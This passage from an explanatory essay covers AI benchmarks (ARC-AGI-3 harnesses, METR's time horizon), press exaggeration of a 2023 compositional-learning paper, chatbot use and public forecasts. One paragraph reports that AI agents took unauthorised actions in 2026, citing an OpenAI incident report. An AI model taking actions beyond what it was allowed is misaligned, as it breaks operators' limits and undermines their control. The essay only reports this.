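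The two September scores come from different harnesses, the programs that pass observations to the model and carry out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons because it doesn't depend on which company made the model. The 99.9% score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it as it works. In a long game, the context has to hold everything the player has found out so far.

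Because the model was the same, the 37-point gap is a good measure of how much the loop can matter. Better models must account for much of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The result is still strong evidence that a frontier model in a suitable loop can explore an unfamiliar setting and find its goal. However, these settings are small simulations, where a bad move only lowers the score.

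### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how much work a system can do without help. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI system attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve which in essence has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A hypothetical system with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed at about 77% of tasks that take a person three hours and about 23% of those that take 48 hours.

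METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, there is only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) explains that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The value for Opus 4.6 is therefore probably the latest that can be taken more or less at face value.

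Even that figure is easy to misread. It refers to the time a person would need, and the AI system may take much less. It is also measured at a success rate of only 50%, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. METR's tasks come with stated goals and clear criteria for success, whereas much real work involves finding out what a client or colleague wants. ARC-AGI-3 tests a simple version of that problem.

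The time horizon is also a poor measure of autonomy in Morris and colleagues' sense, because a company can require a system with a very long horizon to get human approval for every step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using this kind of measurement to gauge goal complexity, which seems closer to what it measures. The MLC network and TRM can't read a task description or operate a computer, so they can't attempt the tasks and have no meaningful horizon.

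AI agents took unauthorised actions on several occasions in 2026, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). These agents were large models that their developers had trained to use tools and given access to computers. A network that can only output a row of coloured circles could not take such actions, even if it learned to combine words more reliably.

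## How press coverage and chatbot use shape expectations

Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper does not mention AGI, but a reader who shared it in an online forum asked whether AGI was now closer. A university press office, a journal's news desk and several technology sites also reported the result, and each added or left out something. Their readers also drew on their own experience of ChatGPT, which was then less than a year old.

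### From the paper to the forum

In their paper's abstract, Lake and Baroni write that they "successfully address" Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, provided the network has been optimised for systematic generalisation. They report its failures on longer outputs and new sentence structures only in the results and discussion, so someone who read just the abstract would not learn that the network had failed at anything.

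Lake and Baroni mention GPT-4 only in passing in the main text, where they call their experiments with it preliminary, and give the details in the supplement. The comparison covered one task with ten queries. GPT-4 got 58% right in its best condition. Lake and Baroni thought it had done "reasonably well" for such a general system and allowed that later models might do better. They also tried text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that programmers could use directly, which got 27% right with the examples sorted by length and 17% with the examples in random order.

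Little of this caution reached the press release from New York University (NYU), where Lake worked. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Mimic Human Compositional Thinking?* is mostly a reprint of that release. The press office reported no scores or failures. It wrote that the new technique "advances the ability of these tools, such as ChatGPT" to combine concepts, but Lake and Baroni had trained a small network from scratch and had not applied the method to ChatGPT. Later in the release, Baroni says more carefully that he thinks the method can improve large language models. Neuroscience News added a picture of a robotic woman and an opening summary that called the human-level results remarkable.

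Like the press office, Baroni mentioned ChatGPT when he described the method, in a short piece for ICREA that explained it in much the same way. He also listed some of the coverage, including Spanish national television, a live radio interview and the major Spanish and Catalan newspapers. *Nature*, which had published the paper, ran a news story headlined "AI 'breakthrough': neural net has human-like ability to generalize language".

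The quotation marks around "breakthrough" show that the word is quoted, probably from Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who had argued with Fodor and Pylyshyn decades earlier. He called the network's performance "a breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic", which limits the breakthrough to one ability. HotHardware includes that quotation in *AI Breakthrough Leaves ChatGPT In The Dust With Human-Like Cognitive Capabilities*, but its headline omits both the quotation marks and the limit. Freethink's *Breakthrough AI learns language with "human-like" efficiency* also leaves "breakthrough" unquoted and puts quotation marks around "human-like" instead. Praising this network's efficiency is odd, because it can learn a new language from 14 examples only after practising on 100,000 other languages.

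HotHardware's article is more careful than its headline. It gives the range of GPT-4's scores, explains that they depended on how the researchers presented the task, and warns that the method might not work for large models at all. But it also says the method, if it does work, "will slash" the rate at which chatbots make things up and allow training on far less data, two effects that Lake and Baroni's experiments did not test.

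Smolensky also gave one of the clearest warnings. In Live Science's *In a 1st, AI neural network captures 'critical aspect of human intelligence'*, he said that the network could handle the types of sentence it had trained on but not new types, and that the work "takes us in that direction but doesn't nail it". The article opens with the claim that neural networks can now "think" more like humans than ever before, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have come away with a quite different view from Smolensky's.

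The fullest account is Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*. In it, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the method doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalisation the network hasn't practised. Every expert the magazine spoke to distinguished the result from AGI, though Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT granted that one could call it "a very, very, very small step in that direction".

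Even this account has faults. Word-by-word translations made up more than twice as large a share of the network's errors as of people's, but the magazine reported that the network, once it had seen people's mistakes, translated word by word as often as people did. The magazine also gave the network's score as 100% "at its best", which is accurate, but few readers would guess from that phrase that Lake and Baroni had used the test to choose the best of ten training runs.

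| Account | Failures outside the practised range | GPT-4's score | Doubts about larger models | Number of practice languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU's press release | No | No | No | No |
| HotHardware | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live Science | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scientific American | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column may be the most important. All four accounts explain that the network improved through practice, and HotHardware quotes Lake comparing this to a child learning its native language. Without the figure of 100,000 languages, a reader will naturally imagine something like a child's practice. The human volunteers had no such preparation, so leaving out the figure also makes the contest between people and network look fairer than it was.

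The forum reader went further than any of the journalists, declaring that the research "finally puts those doubts to rest", meaning Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts about networks, and then asking about AGI. Of the four accounts in the table, only Scientific American's discusses AGI, mainly to explain how far the result is from it. The reader's post reproduces the paper's full abstract and mentions none of the failures, so the reader may have connected the result to AGI from the abstract, without any help from the press.

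### Where exaggeration enters

Research on health news suggests checking press releases before blaming journalists for inflated claims. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories that followed. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper.

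| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The differences between the last two columns are large, but they don't prove that the releases misled the journalists, because some findings may tempt everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, so an accurate release would probably get as much.

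These percentages don't apply to AI, where the typical exaggerations are different. Health writers present a correlation as a cause, whereas writers on AI are more likely to present success at one task as a general ability. But the NYU release fits the pattern, because the claim about ChatGPT was already in it before journalists covered the study.

Experts also simplify one another's work. In their overview of the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues describe a new kind of method that trains a network from scratch on the examples from a single puzzle only, and they list CompressARC, HRM and TRM as systems that use it. This is true of CompressARC, but HRM and TRM each train one network on many puzzles together. Chollet and colleagues also give TRM's size as 7 million parameters and don't mention the far larger table in which TRM stores what it has learned about particular puzzles.

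A journalist who relied on this overview could report in good faith that a tiny network learns each puzzle from nothing, which would make TRM look much more like a general learner than it is. Like the omission of the 100,000 languages, this error makes the learning look more efficient by leaving out the preparation.

### What people see of chatbots

Most people rarely read about neural networks, but many have talked to one. A 2023 Scientific American article suggested that hype and brief encounters with chatbots, which can give "an illusion of hypercompetency", had together inflated people's ideas of what networks can do.

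The illusion is understandable, because a person who can discuss tax law clearly can usually also count, remember what they said a minute ago and notice when a question makes no sense. Listeners learn over a lifetime to expect these abilities together, but a language model can learn to write fluently about a subject without acquiring all the others. Chollet made the same point about chess. Solar-Lezama thought some people would be surprised that GPT-4 did so badly with the invented language, and that surprise would be reasonable in anyone who had just had a pleasant conversation with it.

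This habit also affects how people read about small networks. A reader told that a system "leaves ChatGPT in the dust" may well assume that it can do everything ChatGPT can do and more. The 2023 network had no words for even a simple greeting and could answer only in coloured circles.

Errors can mislead people in the opposite direction. Someone who catches a chatbot in an absurd mistake may conclude that the whole technology is a trick. Scientific American came close to this when it observed that ChatGPT could lose track or contradict itself in a long conversation, and took this as a sign that such models don't truly understand what they write. Whether or not that was a fair judgement of the models of 2023, it would be a mistake to apply it to later ones without examining them.

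In 2023 many people had only seen a weak model. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, used to ask his audiences for a show of hands, and Willison (2023), a programmer, recorded the results on his blog. Nearly everyone had used the free version of ChatGPT, and almost nobody had used GPT-4, which was then available to subscribers. Mollick increasingly thought that most people were unimpressed by something a minority found enormously important because OpenAI had given away the "bad" AI. His audiences were not a random sample, and both models are now long out of date, but the problem he described has recurred with each new generation of models.

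By August 2025 the most important difference was between models that answer at once and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length first. Just after OpenAI released GPT-5, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that Willison (2025) quotes that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Before the rise, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers were not using a reasoning model on a typical day, so even a subscription didn't guarantee that someone had seen the best model available.

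Altman's figure then changed its meaning as others repeated it. Chollet and colleagues wrote that about 7% of free users "have engaged with" the thinking mode, which sounds like the share who had ever tried it. Fast Company Middle East's *Most people are using ChatGPT totally wrong* likewise announced that only a tiny fraction of users "ever touch" such models. The two shares can be very far apart. If the same people used a reasoning model every day, the share who had ever tried one would also be 7%. If instead every free user had an independent 7% chance of using one on any given day, the share who had tried one within 30 days would be

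1 − 0.93³⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. The truth must lie somewhere between these extremes, and Altman's figure can't narrow it down. It does support the weaker claim that reasoning models played a small part in most free users' daily experience at the time.

The gap was still there in April 2026, though it had moved again. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces in part, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who used to lead AI work at Tesla, compared two of OpenAI's products. The free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" in videos that people shared for fun, while the most expensive version of Codex, a coding agent, could work for an hour and reorganise an entire body of code. Willison added that voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model. When he asked it how recent its knowledge was, it answered April 2024, which isn't always a reliable test but fits his description. He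 points out that many people would expect an AI they can talk with to be the cleverest one.

According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, Karpathy described a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability" and thought that many people had settled their opinion after one session with free ChatGPT. Axios divides people into power users, doubters who still associate AI with glitches, and resisters. The resisters object to AI because they think they understand where it is going, so someone's dislike of AI is not evidence that they underrate it.

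### Whether heavy users know better

This part of Karpathy's account is rather flattering to heavy users, since it implies that everyone else hasn't seen enough. He was a heavy user himself, and said on a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to groups of AI agents. But he also explained why coding agents had improved so much. A computer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, so developers can use the results to train a model by trial and error, whereas nobody can score an essay so easily. Businesses also pay well for coding tools, so companies assign more people to work on them.

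Both reasons suggest that progress in coding is a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Chollet and colleagues make a similar point. They give two conditions that a task must meet before current reasoning models can automate it reliably, and one is that its answer can be checked. A programmer who sees an agent do a day's work in an hour has learned something true about programming, but would also have to assume that teaching or nursing can supply the same kind of feedback to conclude that the same will soon happen there.

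People argued publicly about this assumption early in 2026, after Matt Shumer, the head of an AI writing company, published an essay arguing that AI threatened every job done at a computer screen. He described how an agent had written tens of thousands of lines of code for him, tested the resulting app and made decisions about taste. Eadicicco asked several people about the essay for a CNN report, *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*. James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, replied that code has a logical structure and a machine can test whether it works, while many people's jobs are "not structured in that way".

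Landay also doubted that there was much difference between free and paid AI, because companies keep moving their better features down to the free versions. Others disagreed. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the free versions to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid ones to a seasoned one. Emily DeJeu, who teaches the use of AI in business at Carnegie Mellon, thought it was a mistake to judge AI by its free versions alone. They may partly have been talking about different things, since a free chatbot can answer a question nearly as well as a paid one and still be unable to spend an hour working on someone's files.

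Eadicicco also cites a June 2025 estimate that only 3% of AI users were paying subscribers. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic and so has an interest in people believing that unimpressed users have not yet tried the better, paid versions. Shumer's company also sells AI, so neither he nor Menlo is neutral. On the other side, the report mentions METR's July 2025 finding that programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR studied tools from early 2025, so its finding is not a sound basis for judging the agents of late 2026.

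Axios mentions a March 2026 report in which Anthropic found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice may have taught them what to ask for. Or people whose work suits AI may have kept using it, while those who got poor results gave up. In that case, the remaining users would know how well AI handles their own work but overestimate how well it handles other people's.

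Light and heavy users can therefore both mistake the part of AI they have seen for a fair sample of the whole. The more excited readers of the 2023 result made the same mistake when they treated success on one family of invented languages as success in general.

### What the public expects

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Roughly a quarter used one daily, including 12% who did so several times a day and 4% who did so almost constantly. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, used by 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier. Pew had changed the wording of its questions since the earlier survey, which may account for part of the increase.

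When asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten Americans named chatbots, and roughly one in ten named robots or science fiction. Chatbots are the closest thing Americans have to a shared picture of AI, which makes ChatGPT an obvious comparison for headline writers. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. For people who have never opened a chatbot, these summaries may be the only AI text they knowingly read.

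Half of American adults, and about three quarters of those aged 65 and over, didn't use chatbots. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Non-users' beliefs about AI don't come from recent conversations with a chatbot, so press coverage and other people's stories probably matter more to them.

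Using chatbots doesn't seem to make people enthusiastic about AI. Four in ten adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports from the same survey that only 16% expected it to do good. Young adults use AI more than older adults, yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect it to harm both society and themselves. About two thirds of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

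These answers are about whether AI will be good or bad, so they tell us little about how capable people think it is. A pessimist may think AI is useless or that it will soon take everyone's job. To find out whether the public overrates AI, researchers have to ask people for predictions that can later be checked.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, a panel of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Some of the questions concerned METR's time horizon, but for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

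| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected impact of AI by 2040, on a scale up to 10 (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The third row uses a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. All three groups expected AI to matter a great deal, but the public placed it closer to credit cards and the experts closer to electricity. The experts' average had risen by 0.20 since the previous summer and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while the public's had hardly changed.

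On these questions, the public expected less of AI than the people who study it did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots and hype have inflated most people's expectations. The experts could be wrong, and some of them may generalise too freely from what AI can do with code. But on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December.

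The public's two answers about the time horizon also fit together strangely. When the survey began, the horizon stood at 1.5 hours. Reaching 3 hours by the end of the year means one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes

log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 1.4 doublings

and the public's median date for that was 2037, more than ten years later. This works out at one doubling every seven years or so. The same calculation gives the experts a doubling about every three years after 2026 and the superforecasters one about every 15 months. All three groups expected a slowdown, but the public expected progress almost to stop.

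This is weak evidence, because the two medians may come from different people, and someone who has never heard of METR might pick a distant year for anything that sounds difficult. Still, the pattern suggests that people find it easier to accept the next small improvement than to imagine the combined effect of several.

None of this directly measures when the public expects AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, but it gives no such date for the public. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The forum reader may have had a much less demanding definition in mind, and people who use the term in conversation seldom say which definition they mean.

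Surveys like these can't establish that chatbots or headlines cause anyone's beliefs, because people choose what they use and read. A programmer who expects a lot from AI is more likely to pay for a coding agent, and a young person's gloom may come more from the job market than from ChatGPT.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign participants to use a leading coding agent for a month, a free chatbot for a month, or neither. Before and after, everyone would estimate how well current AI does on a list of tasks where its performance is already known. If the coding-agent group became more accurate about coding, Karpathy would be right that exposure closes the gap. If that group also raised its estimates for tasks that AI does badly, that would be evidence that heavy users overrate AI by generalising from coding. A simpler experiment could test the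 effect of the headlines. Half the participants would read that an AI breakthrough had left ChatGPT in the dust, and half that a small network had learned to combine invented words. All would then say whether they thought the new system could hold a conversation.
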